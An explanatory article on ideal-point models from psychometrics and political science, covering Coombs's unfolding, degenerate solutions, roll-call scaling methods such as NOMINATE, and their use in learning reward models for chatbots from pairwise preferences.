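# Ideal-point models from political science and their use in reward learning

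## The basic model: people prefer what lies near them

An ideal-point model is a statistical model of choice that places people and options in one shared space. It assumes that a person tends to prefer whichever option lies nearer to their own position. That position is called their ideal point, because the option they would like best would sit there. The model suits attributes that people want in moderation but in different amounts. Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of the psychologist who developed the idea, gives temperature, risk and conservatism as examples. He contrasts them with money and pain, since everyone prefers more money and less pain.

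Coombs proposed the model around 1950 to recover a common scale from many people's rankings. Poole and Rosenthal (1985), in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, used a version of it to recover the positions of members of the US Congress from their recorded votes. Since the preprint *PAL* (2024) appeared, machine-learning researchers have used the model to predict which of two AI responses a particular user will prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explicitly connects this recent work to the older traditions. In all of this work, a model may predict choices well and still misrepresent where people stand, so good predictions alone are not enough to show that the positions mean anything.

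### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers cannot write down everything that makes a chatbot's response good, but most people can say which of two responses they prefer. So developers repeatedly show annotators a prompt with two responses and record which one they choose. They use these choices to train a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. They then train the chatbot further to produce responses with high numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such choices. When asked who is president of South Africa, one language model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the annotator preferred that answer.

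The annotator never states a reward, so the developers have to infer it from the choices. Their usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, calling the scores "playing strengths", and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each response a has a score r(a), and the chance that a person picks a over b depends only on the gap between the two scores:

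P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

This is the logistic function of the gap. The gap therefore equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a's chance of winning to b's. A gap of 0 means an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A gap of 3 gives a penalty of about 0.05, while a gap of −3 gives a penalty of about 3.05, which the next training step shifts the scores to reduce. Real choices may not fit any set of scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training then approaches the closest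 available fit, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. The pairs that developers choose to show therefore partly determine what the reward model learns.

### Texts as points

A reward model has to score responses that weren't in its training data, so it computes the score from the text. It first turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. OpenAI says that a small distance between two of its embeddings suggests that the texts are closely related. Liu and colleagues give the length of the list as 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 model and 12,288 for GPT-3. In the simplest design, the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. In practice, developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that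 outputs a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons.

An ideal-point model can treat a text as a point because the text's embedding is a list of numbers, which can serve as coordinates. Which texts lie near each other depends on how the embedding model was trained. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that a model trained to put paraphrases close together will not necessarily put a question close to its correct answer, because their wording differs so much. By the same reasoning, two responses that are close together in an off-the-shelf embedding may not be ones that a user likes equally. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, the conference version of the 2024 preprint, accept that a ready-made distance may not match people's sense of similarity. They train a function f that maps the embeddings into a new space, where f(x) is the learned position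 of response x.

### The ideal-point formula

Write u_i for the ideal point of user i. The model is then:

log-odds that user i prefers a to b = −‖u_i − f(a)‖² + ‖u_i − f(b)‖²

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. If a lies nearer to the user than b does, the log-odds are positive and the user picks a more often than not. As Chen and colleagues note, this is Bradley–Terry again with a particular score, minus the squared distance from the response to the ideal point. The one real change is that the score now carries the subscript i, so two users can rank the same responses in opposite orders and both be right. (A user-dependent score does not require a map. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system with K shared reward functions, in which each annotator has K non-negative weights that sum to one.)

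When the space is a single line and a lies to the left of b, the formula simplifies:

log-odds that user i prefers a to b = 2 × (b − a) × (midpoint of a and b − u_i)

A user exactly at the midpoint between options a and b has no preference. Users to the left of it lean towards a, and users to the right lean towards b. This preference gets stronger the further the user is from the midpoint and the further apart the two options are.

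Squaring the distance is a further assumption, beyond the idea that people prefer what is near. Coombs's original model has no probabilities, and a person simply prefers the nearer option. With squared distances and a logistic curve, a person at 0 choosing between options at 10 and 11 has log-odds of 21 in favour of the nearer one, and so is almost certain to choose it. In the working paper behind the 1985 article, Poole and Rosenthal (1983) instead expected that a politician would hardly notice small departures from the ideal point, would react sharply at middling distances, and would see little difference between two options that were both very far away. They therefore used a bell-shaped function of distance, under which the person at 0 would be nearly indifferent between 10 and 11.

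### One reward for three users

Suppose a prompt has a terse response at position 0, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 2, and three users have ideal points at 0, 1 and 2. For the user at 0, the squared distances to the responses are 0, 1 and 4. The log-odds that this user prefers medium to long are therefore −1 + 4 = 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. The other users' and pairs' probabilities in the table are calculated the same way, and the last row averages the three users.

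| | medium over terse | medium over long | terse over long |
|---|---|---|---|
| User at 0 | 27% | 95% | 98% |
| User at 1 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| User at 2 | 95% | 27% | 2% |
| All three pooled | 65% | 65% | 50% |

A single Bradley–Terry reward function, with 0.62 for medium and 0 for each of the others, reproduces the pooled choices in the last row exactly. It ranks medium first, though two of the three users have another favourite. Because the fit is exact, a developer who saw only the pooled percentages would find no sign that anything had gone wrong.

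Medium wins because of a general property of the method. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when a Bradley–Terry fit ignores differences between people, it ranks the options by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each response must equal its actual average win rate, since otherwise a small change in that response's score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response, and a real reward model has neither. The result still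 seems right about the direction of the effect, which is to favor broadly acceptable responses over those with strong support from a few people.

*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The direction of the effect is still informative: broad acceptability counts for more than strong support from a few.")*

The effect is clearer if the middle user moves to 0, so that two users want terse responses and one wants long ones. In the pooled choices, terse now beats medium 50.3% of the time and long 66% of the time. If all pairs appear equally often, a single reward for all users still ranks medium highest, because medium beats long 72% of the time. This gives medium an average win rate of 61%, against 58% for terse.

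These pooled choices no longer fit Bradley–Terry, even though each user follows the model exactly. Terse beats medium 72% of the time, and medium beats long equally often. Any set of scores that matched those rates would imply that terse beats long at least 72% of the time, but the true figure is 66%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) warns more generally that a family of models can explain every individual and still fail to explain the population.

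Training can turn a modest gap in reward into a large gap in how often the chatbot gives each response. In the idealized setting that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. In the first version of the example, where the gap is 0.62, a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give each response ends up giving the medium one 48% of the time with β at 1 and 92% of the time with β at 5. With β at 5, the users at 0 and 2 each see their favourite about once in 25 responses.

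### What choices can reveal about positions

Statisticians call a quantity identified if no two different values of it imply the same probabilities for all observable choices. Bradley–Terry scores are not identified, but this is harmless. Choice probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The data therefore determine the gaps but not the overall level. Fang and colleagues list the usual remedies, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to set one of them to zero.

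A more serious problem with the pooled example is that placing all three users at 1 and the responses at 0.21, 1 and 1.79 gives the same pooled percentages as in the table. If the record doesn't show who made which choice, no amount of data can distinguish a population that disagrees about length from one that agrees on medium and chooses somewhat erratically. User labels rule out this second map, but other ambiguities remain. For example, moving every user and every response 10 units to the right changes no distances and therefore no predictions. A model can predict well even when its positions are not identified, because all maps that give the same choice probabilities fit the data equally well.

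Voting errors can help researchers estimate where the outcomes lie. Poole and Rosenthal consider legislators who always vote for the nearer of two outcomes. Outcomes at 0 and 2 then produce the same votes as outcomes at 0.5 and 1.5, because both pairs have their midpoint at 1 and everyone to the left of 1 votes the same way. Researchers can recover the order of the midpoints from such votes, but not the positions of the outcomes. If legislators sometimes make errors, researchers can distinguish the two cases, because members near the midpoint split more evenly when the outcomes are close together.

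## Unfolding: recovering one scale from many rankings

Legislators who always vote for the nearer outcome reveal only the order of the midpoints between outcomes. Clyde Coombs showed in 1950 that researchers can still learn something about distances from such an order if people rank several items. He assumed that people and items have fixed positions on one line, which he called the joint scale, and that each person ranks the items from nearest to farthest. The researcher sees only the rankings and must reconstruct the line from them.

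*Advances in multidimensional unfolding* (Busing, 2010) quotes the image behind the method's name. If the joint scale had a hinge at a person's ideal point, folding the left half onto the right would put the items in order of their distance from the hinge. That order is the person's ranking, or individual scale. In unfolding, researchers work backwards from many people's rankings, looking for one joint scale that could have produced them all.

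### Four items on a line

Suppose four answers to the same question differ only in length. A has 50 words, B has 300, C has 500 and D has 600. Someone whose ideal length is 350 words is 50 words away from B, 150 from C, 250 from D and 300 from A, and so ranks them B, C, D, A.

A person's ranking can change only at the midpoint between two items, where both are equally far away. Four items form six pairs, so there are six midpoints, here at 175, 275, 325, 400, 450 and 550 words. These cut the line into seven intervals, and everyone within an interval gives the same ranking.

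| Ideal length in words | Ranking |
|---|---|
| below 175 | A B C D |
| 175 to 275 | B A C D |
| 275 to 325 | B C A D |
| 325 to 400 | B C D A |
| 400 to 450 | C B D A |
| 450 to 550 | C D B A |
| above 550 | D C B A |

There are 24 ways to rank four items, so 17 of them do not occur on this line. For example, nobody on it likes the shortest answer best and the longest second best. A line with n items allows n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings, so nine items allow 37 of the 362,880 possible rankings.

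A researcher who didn't know the lengths could recover the order of the answers from these rankings. The answer farthest from any person always lies at one end of the line, and only A and D come last, so A and D must be the two ends. Among the people who put D last, A or C always comes third, so B must lie between A and C. The order is therefore A, B, C, D or the reverse.

### What rankings reveal about distances

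If we know only the order of the items, eight rankings are possible: the seven in the table and C, B, A, D. But no single line allows all eight, as van Blokland-Vogelesang (1993) explains in *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding*. A line can allow only one of B, C, D, A and C, B, A, D, depending on the gaps between the items.

To see why, take someone who ranks the items B, C, D, A. This person is nearer to D than to A, so their ideal point u lies to the right of the midpoint between A and D. They are also nearer to B than to C, so u lies to the left of the midpoint between B and C. Using the letters for the items' positions:

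(A + D)/2 < u < (B + C)/2

Rearranging the outer terms gives D − C < B − A, so the gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between C and D. In the example, these gaps are 250 and 100 words. A researcher can learn this from one person's ranking, without anyone giving a number. Someone who ranked the items C, B, A, D would imply the opposite. If both rankings turn up, either somebody made a mistake or these people don't share a scale.

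This is much less than a full set of distances. The rankings don't show how much larger the first gap is, and with four items they show nothing about the gap between B and C. More items allow more comparisons. For a single order of the items, Van Blokland-Vogelesang gives twelve possible midpoint orders with five items and about 4.5 billion with nine. Coombs said his scale "falls logically between an interval scale and an ordinal scale". An ordinal scale gives only the order of the items, while an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also gives the relative sizes of the gaps.

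### Rankings that contradict the model

The model is testable because it rules out 17 of the 24 possible rankings of four items. Someone who ranked the items at random would fit a given line with probability 7/24, and ten such people would all fit it about once in 224,000 tries. Even though the researcher can choose among 24 lines (twelve orders of the items, each with two midpoint orders), the chance that some line fits all ten people is at most about 1 in 9,000. A perfect fit would therefore be strong evidence that they share a scale. By contrast, a model that gives each person a private score for each item can match all 24 rankings, so a perfect fit would be uninformative.

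A shared scale also matters for pooling people's preferences. If three people rank three items A B C, B C A and C A B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In 1954 Coombs and Goodman showed that such a cycle cannot occur when everyone's ranking fits the same joint scale. Majority choices then reproduce the median person's ranking.

In practice, there are nearly always some people whose rankings don't fit the line. Van Blokland-Vogelesang therefore counts how many swaps of neighbouring items it would take to turn each person's ranking into one that the line allows, and picks the line that needs the fewest swaps in total. She applied this to 600 people's yes-or-no answers to five statements about nuclear energy, and 81% of them fitted the best line exactly. For nine statements about car use, only 49% of one sample fitted exactly, as did 55% of another sample questioned after an information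 campaign.

The nuclear result is less impressive than it looks. Yes-or-no answers leave many ties, and the program can break them in whichever way fits the line best. A person therefore fits whenever the statements they accept are next to each other on the line. With five statements, 16 of the 32 possible answer patterns meet this condition, so half of all people would fit if they answered by tossing coins. With nine statements, only 46 of 512 patterns do, or 9%. Coin tosses are a crude baseline because some statements are more popular than others, but the comparison suggests that the 49% may be the better evidence for a shared scale.

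### Several dimensions

People may care about more than length. In 1960 Bennett and Hays extended the model to several dimensions, with hobbies as their example. Each hobby has a position on several attributes, and each person has an ideal combination of those attributes and ranks the hobbies by their distance from it. Coombs built on this work in his 1964 book.

Extra dimensions make the model harder to contradict. Four items in a plane allow at most 18 of the 24 possible rankings, but in three dimensions they can allow all 24. They do so, for example, when placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Its corners are interchangeable, so if one ranking is possible, all of them are. By the same reasoning, n items in n − 1 dimensions can fit any collection of rankings.

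Bennett and Hays had no practical way of finding such a map from real data. Shepard in 1962 and Kruskal in 1964 made it a job for a computer by defining a measure of misfit and searching for the map with the least of it. Applied to people and items, the search goes as follows:

1. Start with some arrangement of people and items, and compute the distance d_ij from each person i to each item j.
2. For each person, find target numbers γ_ij that are as close as possible to these distances but never decrease from the person's favourite item to their least favourite.
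3. Move the points to reduce the misfit, which is the sum of (γ_ij − d_ij)² over all people and items, and repeat.

For example, suppose someone ranks three items in the order A, B, C, while the current map puts them at distances 1, 3 and 2. The closest targets that respect the ranking are 1, 2.5 and 2.5, so this person contributes 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the misfit. The next step moves B closer to the person and C farther away.

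Because the program moves the points step by step, it can get stuck in a poor arrangement. Bakker and Poole (2011), in *Bayesian Metric Multidimensional Scaling*, mapped US senators by how often they voted the same way. Only 3 of their 1,001 random starting arrangements led to the best solution. They were maximizing a probability rather than minimizing Kruskal's misfit, so this problem isn't limited to the older method.

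### Degenerate solutions

The targets cannot decrease, but they can stay level. If the program puts all the people at one point and all the items at another point one unit away, every distance is 1, every target can also be 1, and the misfit is zero. This map fits any rankings, and psychometricians call it a degenerate solution. Requiring the targets to increase would not help, since they could increase by a negligible amount.

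Researchers found many variants of this. Busing reran older programs on a standard test case, in which 21 business students and their wives each ranked 15 breakfast items. Several programs put most of the items on a circle, with many of the people bunched in the middle. Roskam had found similar rings in his 1968 dissertation and suspected that people's preferences did not follow a distance model. According to Busing, the rings instead came from a flaw in the fitting criterion.

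Roskam tried dividing the misfit by the variance of each person's distances, and Kruskal and Carroll did the same a year later. When all the distances are equal, this gives zero divided by zero, so the exactly degenerate map no longer counts as a perfect fit. But maps very close to it can still score well. If the differences between distances shrink tenfold, the misfit and the variance both shrink a hundredfold, and their ratio stays the same. De Leeuw proved in 1983 that the program can therefore settle arbitrarily close to a degenerate map. He also reported Heiser's suspicion that the informative maps in the literature were probably informative only because the programs had stopped too early.

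Busing, Groenen and Heiser found the cause in a 2005 article, which Busing adapted for his thesis. The method can produce a map with equal distances and zero misfit exactly when it is free to add a constant to the targets. It has that freedom with rankings, because adding 5 to every target doesn't change their order. The same is true of numerical ratings if the method may convert them into targets by the formula α + β × rating, since it can then set β to zero and make every target equal to α. Giving some of the data more weight, as other researchers had proposed, therefore cannot solve the problem.

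One remedy is to hold the constant fixed, as Borg and Groenen's 2005 textbook does in its version of an earlier repair. Bakker and Poole go further and treat survey respondents' ratings of politicians as noisy measurements of distance. The drawback is that researchers must then trust the numbers, whereas Coombs wanted to use only rankings.

### Penalizing equal distances

Busing, Groenen and Heiser instead leave the constant free and penalize targets that hardly vary. They measure the variation by υ, the standard deviation of a person's targets divided by their mean. Targets of 1, 2 and 3 have the same standard deviation as targets of 101, 102 and 103, but υ is 0.41 for the first set and 0.008 for the second. For one person, the program minimizes:

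misfit^λ × (1 + ω/υ²)

With ω at 0.5, the factor in brackets is 4 for the first set and about 7,800 for the second. For several people, the program multiplies their combined misfit by the average of their factors. If it multiplied each person's misfit by that person's own factor instead, a very good fit could offset the same person's flat targets.

The power λ matters as much as the penalty. Near a degenerate map, shrinking the variation tenfold cuts the misfit a hundredfold and raises the penalty about a hundredfold. With λ at 1 the two changes cancel, as they did when Roskam divided by the variance. With λ at 0.5 the misfit term falls only tenfold, so the product rises tenfold and the program moves away from the degenerate map.

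The penalty can also be too strong. In simulations with noise-free rankings and random starting points, the program recovered the true map 98% of the time when λ and ω were both 0.5. When λ was 0.1 and ω was still 0.5, it never recovered the map, because the penalty pushed it towards equally spaced targets even if the true distances were not equally spaced.

Busing compares the new program, PREFSCAL, with several others on the breakfast rankings. One is KYST, an older program that divides by the variance. Another weights the data and has no penalty.

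| | Variance accounted for | Average rank correlation | Variation in a person's targets (υ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting, no penalty | 100% | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| KYST | 83% | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| PREFSCAL | 81% | 0.80 | 0.58 |

A researcher who went by the first column would choose the empty map and rank PREFSCAL last. For 15 of the 42 people, KYST gave every item except the least preferred the same target, though its map looks reasonable at first sight. The PREFSCAL map separates soft breads from hard ones in one direction and fattening items from non-fat ones in the other. This interpretation is the researchers' own, but others could check it against the foods.

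In *Interpreting degenerate solutions in unfolding by use of the vector model* (van Deun, Groenen and colleagues, 2005), some of the same researchers argue that many of the older, supposedly degenerate maps fit well and contain information. One common type puts a few people far from a compact cluster of everything else. Their distance from the cluster means little, but their direction shows which items they prefer, because the items on their side of the cluster are slightly closer to them. This seems right for maps that are nearly degenerate, but if the distances really are equal, there are no differences to interpret.

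### What changes with a logistic likelihood

The equal-distance problem depends on Kruskal's criterion and need not arise in a model that uses a logistic curve to turn distances into choice probabilities. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2024) computes the probability of a vote this way, directly from squared distances, and the ideal-point version of Bradley–Terry does the same for comparisons. Neither model has adjustable targets between the distances and the data. If a user is equally far from every response, the model gives each choice a probability of 50%, and the training penalty is log 2, or about 0.69, per comparison, the same as for pure guessing. The equal-distance map was optimal under Kruskal's criterion, but here training will move away from it as soon as the choices show any pattern.

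A logistic model can still fit perfectly without recovering a map, if it has enough dimensions. Give each response a dimension of its own, so that the first sits at (1, 0, 0, …), the second at (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. The ideal-point formula then becomes:

log-odds that user i prefers a to b = 2 × (u_ia − u_ib)

Here u_ia is the user's coordinate on the dimension for response a. The ideal point is now a list of the user's own scores, one for each response. These scores can reproduce any ranking, and multiplying them by a large enough number brings the training penalty arbitrarily close to zero. Every response is equally far from every other, so the map doesn't show which responses are alike.

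Real embeddings are arranged differently, but they leave similar freedom to fit any ranking. Suppose a user has ranked 20 responses, each with a fixed position in a 768-dimensional space. Unless the positions happen to line up in special ways, some ideal point will reproduce any ranking the user gives, because the ideal point has 768 adjustable coordinates and only 19 independent gaps between scores to match. A good fit is therefore evidence that the user and the responses belong on a common map only if the model restricts where ideal points can lie, so that some rankings would not have fitted, or if it also predicts choices held out of training.

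## Roll-call scaling: recovering positions from votes

With embeddings, a developer can compute a starting position for every response from its text. Researchers who study legislatures have only a table of roll-call votes, which are votes where the clerk records each member's yes or no by name. The table has one row for each member and one column for each vote. The researchers have to use it to estimate both where the members stand and what each bill offered them.

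A bill has two possible outcomes, passage or failure, and failure often just leaves the existing law in place. On a single line, each member adds one unknown position and each bill adds two, one for each outcome. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) counts 1,168 unknowns for the US Senate of 1997–98, which had 100 members and held 534 non-unanimous votes.

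Recovering positions is feasible because the table contains about 53,000 votes and because placing members on a line rules out nearly all voting patterns. If members vote without error, each vote splits them at the bill's midpoint, so a given left-to-right order of 100 senators allows only 200 of the more than 10^30 possible patterns. As with rankings, a good fit across hundreds of divided votes is therefore evidence of a shared scale.

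### Each bill becomes a slope and a cutting point

Call the position of the yes outcome y and that of the no outcome n. If a member's utility from an outcome is minus the squared distance to it, the earlier formula for two responses on a line also gives the advantage of yes over no for member i:

−(u_i − y)² + (u_i − n)² = 2(y − n)u_i − (y² − n²) = 2(y − n) × (u_i − (y + n)/2)

The squares of u_i cancel, leaving a straight line with a slope of twice the gap between the two outcomes. The line crosses zero at their midpoint, which political scientists call the cutting point.

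Real members are less predictable than this, so researchers add random noise to each utility and assume the member votes for the option with the larger total. If the noise follows an extreme-value distribution, the advantage of yes is exactly the log-odds of a yes vote, as in the ideal-point version of Bradley–Terry. Clinton and colleagues mainly use normally distributed noise, which gives a very similar S-shaped curve.

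If a bill's no outcome is at 0 and its yes outcome is at 1, the log-odds of a yes vote are 2u_i − 1, and the cutting point is 0.5.

| Member's position | Squared distance to yes | Squared distance to no | Log-odds of yes | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

Educational testers call the same formula the two-parameter item-response model. In their version, u_i is a student's ability and each column of the table is a test question. The cutting point is the question's difficulty. The slope, called the question's discrimination, measures how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Jackman (2001) interprets the slopes of bills the same way in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*. If a bill's slope is indistinguishable from zero, support for it is unrelated to members'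 positions on the line.

The equivalence lets political scientists use the testers' methods. But the same formula applies to arithmetic tests, where students have no ideal point and more ability is always better. A good fit therefore cannot show, on its own, that members prefer policies close to their own positions.

The votes alone also don't determine where a bill's two outcomes lie, because the slope is really twice the gap between them divided by the amount of noise in that vote. Outcomes at −0.5 and 1.5 with twice the noise give the same slope and cutting point as outcomes at 0 and 1, so every member's vote probabilities are the same. Poole and Rosenthal argued that voting errors help researchers locate the outcomes, but this works only if the researchers also assume how noisy each vote is.

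With several dimensions, the cutting point becomes a line or plane at right angles to the line between the two outcomes. Even if the noise level is known, the votes no longer determine where the outcomes are. *The Quadratic Utility Model*, from Voteview, a website that publishes congressional roll calls and software for analysing them, shows that both outcomes can shift together, parallel to the cutting line or plane, without changing the odds of any vote. For example, moving the outcomes from (0, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 5) and (1, 5) changes each member's two squared distances by the same amount, so the log-odds remain 2 × (the member's first coordinate) − 1. Researchers can therefore learn from the votes how a bill divided the chamber without learning what it proposed.

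### Four ways to fit the map

In a 1985 article, Poole and Rosenthal described NOMINATE, an early program based on an explicit model of how legislators choose their votes. In 1997, Heckman and Snyder published a method based on factor analysis that required less computation. Poole introduced optimal classification in 2000, and Clinton and colleagues added a Bayesian method in 2004.

| | Utility | Noise | Fitting | What comes out |
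|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMINATE | Bell-shaped function of distance | Extreme-value | Maximum likelihood in three alternating steps | Positions between −1 and 1, and a midpoint and outcomes for each bill |
| Linear factor model | Minus squared distance | Uniform | Factor analysis | Positions with arbitrary scale and direction |
| Optimal classification | Any symmetric, single-peaked function | No assumed distribution | Search for the fewest wrong predictions | On a line, the order of members and cutting points |
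| Bayesian model | Minus squared distance | Normal or extreme-value | Repeated random draws | A probability distribution for every position, slope and cutting point |

NOMINATE stands for "nominal three-step estimation". The program starts from rough positions for members and bills and estimates the height of the bell curve, which determines how much distance outweighs noise. It then holds the members' positions fixed and estimates each bill separately, and finally holds the bills fixed and estimates each member separately. This turns one problem with over a thousand unknowns into many problems with one or two. Poole and Rosenthal found that the program nearly always settled within five rounds on Senate votes from 1979 to 1981. On simulated senators who never made errors, it did not settle, but when they stopped it after five rounds it had recovered the senators' order almost perfectly. It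 recovered the distances between them less accurately, as one would expect with errorless votes.

Clinton and colleagues also alternate between members and bills, but at each step they draw a plausible value at random instead of looking for the best one:

1. For every vote, draw a number for the member's hidden preference for yes over no, positive if the member voted yes and negative if the member voted no.
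2. Treat the members' positions as known, and use regression on these numbers to draw a slope and cutting point for each bill.
3. Treat the bills as known, and use regression again to draw a position for each member.

They usually repeat this between 50,000 and 500,000 times. The saved draws show how probable each arrangement of members is, so researchers can answer questions about the chamber by counting draws. For instance, ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so the 60th senator from the left is important when liberals want to pass something. In the Senate of 1999–2000, that senator was Ted Stevens with probability 41% and John Warner with probability 26%. The estimate of the 60th senator's position was still quite precise.

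The method took 6.4 hours to run 150,000 rounds on one session of the House. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same squared-distance utility with a logistic curve but calculates positions and their margins of error much faster.

Optimal classification works without probabilities. The program looks for the member positions and cutting planes that classify the most votes correctly, according to Voteview's *How The Optimal Classification Scaling (OC) Program Works*. Suppose five members, from left to right, vote no, no, yes, no, yes. A cut after the second member gets one vote wrong, and so does a cut after the fourth, so we cannot choose between them from this bill alone. Stretching the line does not change the number of errors, so in one dimension the method recovers only the members' order.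 A wrong guess about the shape of utility or noise cannot distort the result, provided that utility falls off equally on both sides of the ideal point.

Heckman and Snyder (1996), in *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes*, the working paper behind their article, make the probability of a yes vote a straight-line function of position. A line that matches the S-curve of the earlier example at its cutting point gives the member at 1 a 75% chance of voting yes, close to the 73% in the table, but gives the member at −1 an impossible chance of −25%. Clinton and colleagues also find the noise assumption odd. The difference between two independent noise terms of the same kind can't be uniform, so the model requires uniform noise on one outcome and none on the other.

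The linear model needs only factor analysis, which is so fast that both NOMINATE and the Bayesian method use it or something similar to get starting values. For the 1999–2000 House, a closely related linear method placed the most extreme members closer together than either curved model did. Heckman and Snyder concluded that congressional voting has more dimensions than Poole and Rosenthal had found.

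### Judging the fit

The simplest measure of fit is the share of votes that the model predicts correctly, if we take any probability above 50% as a prediction of yes. This share can be high even if the positions are useless. When a bill passes by 90 votes to 10, anyone who guesses yes for every member is right 90% of the time. Poole and Rosenthal therefore compare the model's errors with the number of votes on the losing side, which is how many errors this guess would make:

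reduction in error = (votes on the losing side − model's errors) / votes on the losing side

A model that makes 10 errors in 100 votes on a bill is 90% accurate, whatever the margin. Compared with guessing that everyone votes with the majority, the model reduces error by zero if the bill passed 90 to 10, and by 35/45, or 78%, if it passed 55 to 45.

Poole, Lewis and colleagues fitted W-NOMINATE, a later version of the program, to the Senate of 1967–68 and report several measures in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*.

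| | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Votes predicted correctly | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Reduction in error, all bills together | 35% | 48% |
| Geometric mean probability | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The first two rows imply that always guessing the majority side would have been right about 70% of the time, so the single dimension adds only about 10 percentage points to reach the 80.5% in the first column. That gain is still useful because it removes about a third of the errors that guessing would make. The second dimension removes more, though some improvement was almost certain because the program fitted the extra positions to the same votes.

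The geometric mean probability takes the model's confidence into account. To calculate it, researchers multiply the probabilities that the model gave to the votes members actually cast, then take the nth root, where n is the number of votes. A model that assigns 50% to every vote scores 0.5. If a model gives one actual vote 90% and another 10%, the ordinary average is also 0.5, but the geometric mean is only 0.3, because a confident mistake lowers the score more than an equally confident correct prediction raises it.

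This measure is also useful for single members and bills. In 1979, 1980 and 1981, Senator William Proxmire had a geometric mean near 0.40, while no other senator fell below 0.50. The program placed him in the centre because that position fits best when a member's votes look random. A member placed in the centre may therefore be a moderate or someone whose votes the line does not describe, and researchers need the member's own geometric mean to tell which. Leaving Proxmire out hardly changed the other senators' positions. The bills that fit poorly included ones on tobacco subsidies, a waterway project and congressional pay, where local or personal interests cut across the usual liberal–conservative division.

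### The House of 1999–2000

Clinton and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional model to 444,326 votes cast by 440 members of the House of Representatives on 1,073 roll calls. It predicted 89.9% of the votes correctly. For 1,007 of the roll calls, or 94%, the slope was clearly different from zero. Of the 66 that the single dimension did not explain, 64 were lopsided, with a split of 60% to 40% or wider. The members' positions correlated at 0.996 with those from W-NOMINATE.

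They conclude that one dimension describes these votes very well, and the slopes support this. The 89.9% is harder to interpret because they don't report how often guessing the majority would have been right. The model would have removed two-thirds of the errors if that figure were 70%, as in the Senate of 1967–68, but only half if it were 80%.

The correlation shows that the choice between a bell curve and a squared distance mattered little here. It is much weaker evidence that the positions are the members' own policy views. Both programs treat members' votes as independent of each other once the positions are known. If party leaders press their members to vote together, both programs will count the effect of that pressure as a difference in position.

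Clinton and colleagues tested how much this could matter in the Senate of 1997–98. They gave each close vote an extra term that shifts all Democrats towards yes or no, relative to Republicans. They assumed no shift on the 257 votes where at least 65% of senators were on the same side, because the data cannot separate shifts from positions if every vote may have a shift.

Of the other 277 votes, 93 showed a clear shift. Even the smallest of these shifts would give an otherwise undecided Democrat a 73% chance of voting yes and an otherwise undecided Republican a 27% chance. The standard model placed every Democrat to the left of every Republican. With the extra term, the parties overlapped, and John Breaux, the most conservative Democrat, had about the same position as the Republicans Arlen Specter and James Jeffords.

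The researchers acknowledge that some of this effect may come from interest groups that lobby only one party, rather than from party leaders. Their result also depends on the assumption about lopsided votes, which the votes cannot confirm. But it shows that the gap between the parties on the standard map is partly a product of the model. Whether senators vote with their party out of conviction or under pressure matters to a researcher who wants to know what they believe, though it may not matter to one who only wants to predict votes.

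### Members at the edge of the scale

Some members vote the same way on almost everything, and their votes then set no limit on how extreme their estimated positions can be. Suppose a member votes yes on the bill from the earlier example, for which the log-odds are 2u_i − 1. The model gives this vote a probability of 73% if the member is at 1, 95% at 2 and 99.99% at 5. If the member also chooses the right-hand outcome on every other bill, moving the estimate further right always improves the fit, though by smaller and smaller amounts, so maximum likelihood never settles on a position.

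In the Bayesian model, a prior stops this drift. A prior is a probability distribution that represents what the researcher assumes about positions before seeing any votes, here usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It adds a penalty of u_i²/2, which grows as the member moves away from 0. If the slopes and cutting points are known and all the bills are like the one in the example, a member's most probable position is 0.75 after one yes vote, about 1.7 after ten, and about 2.65 after a hundred.

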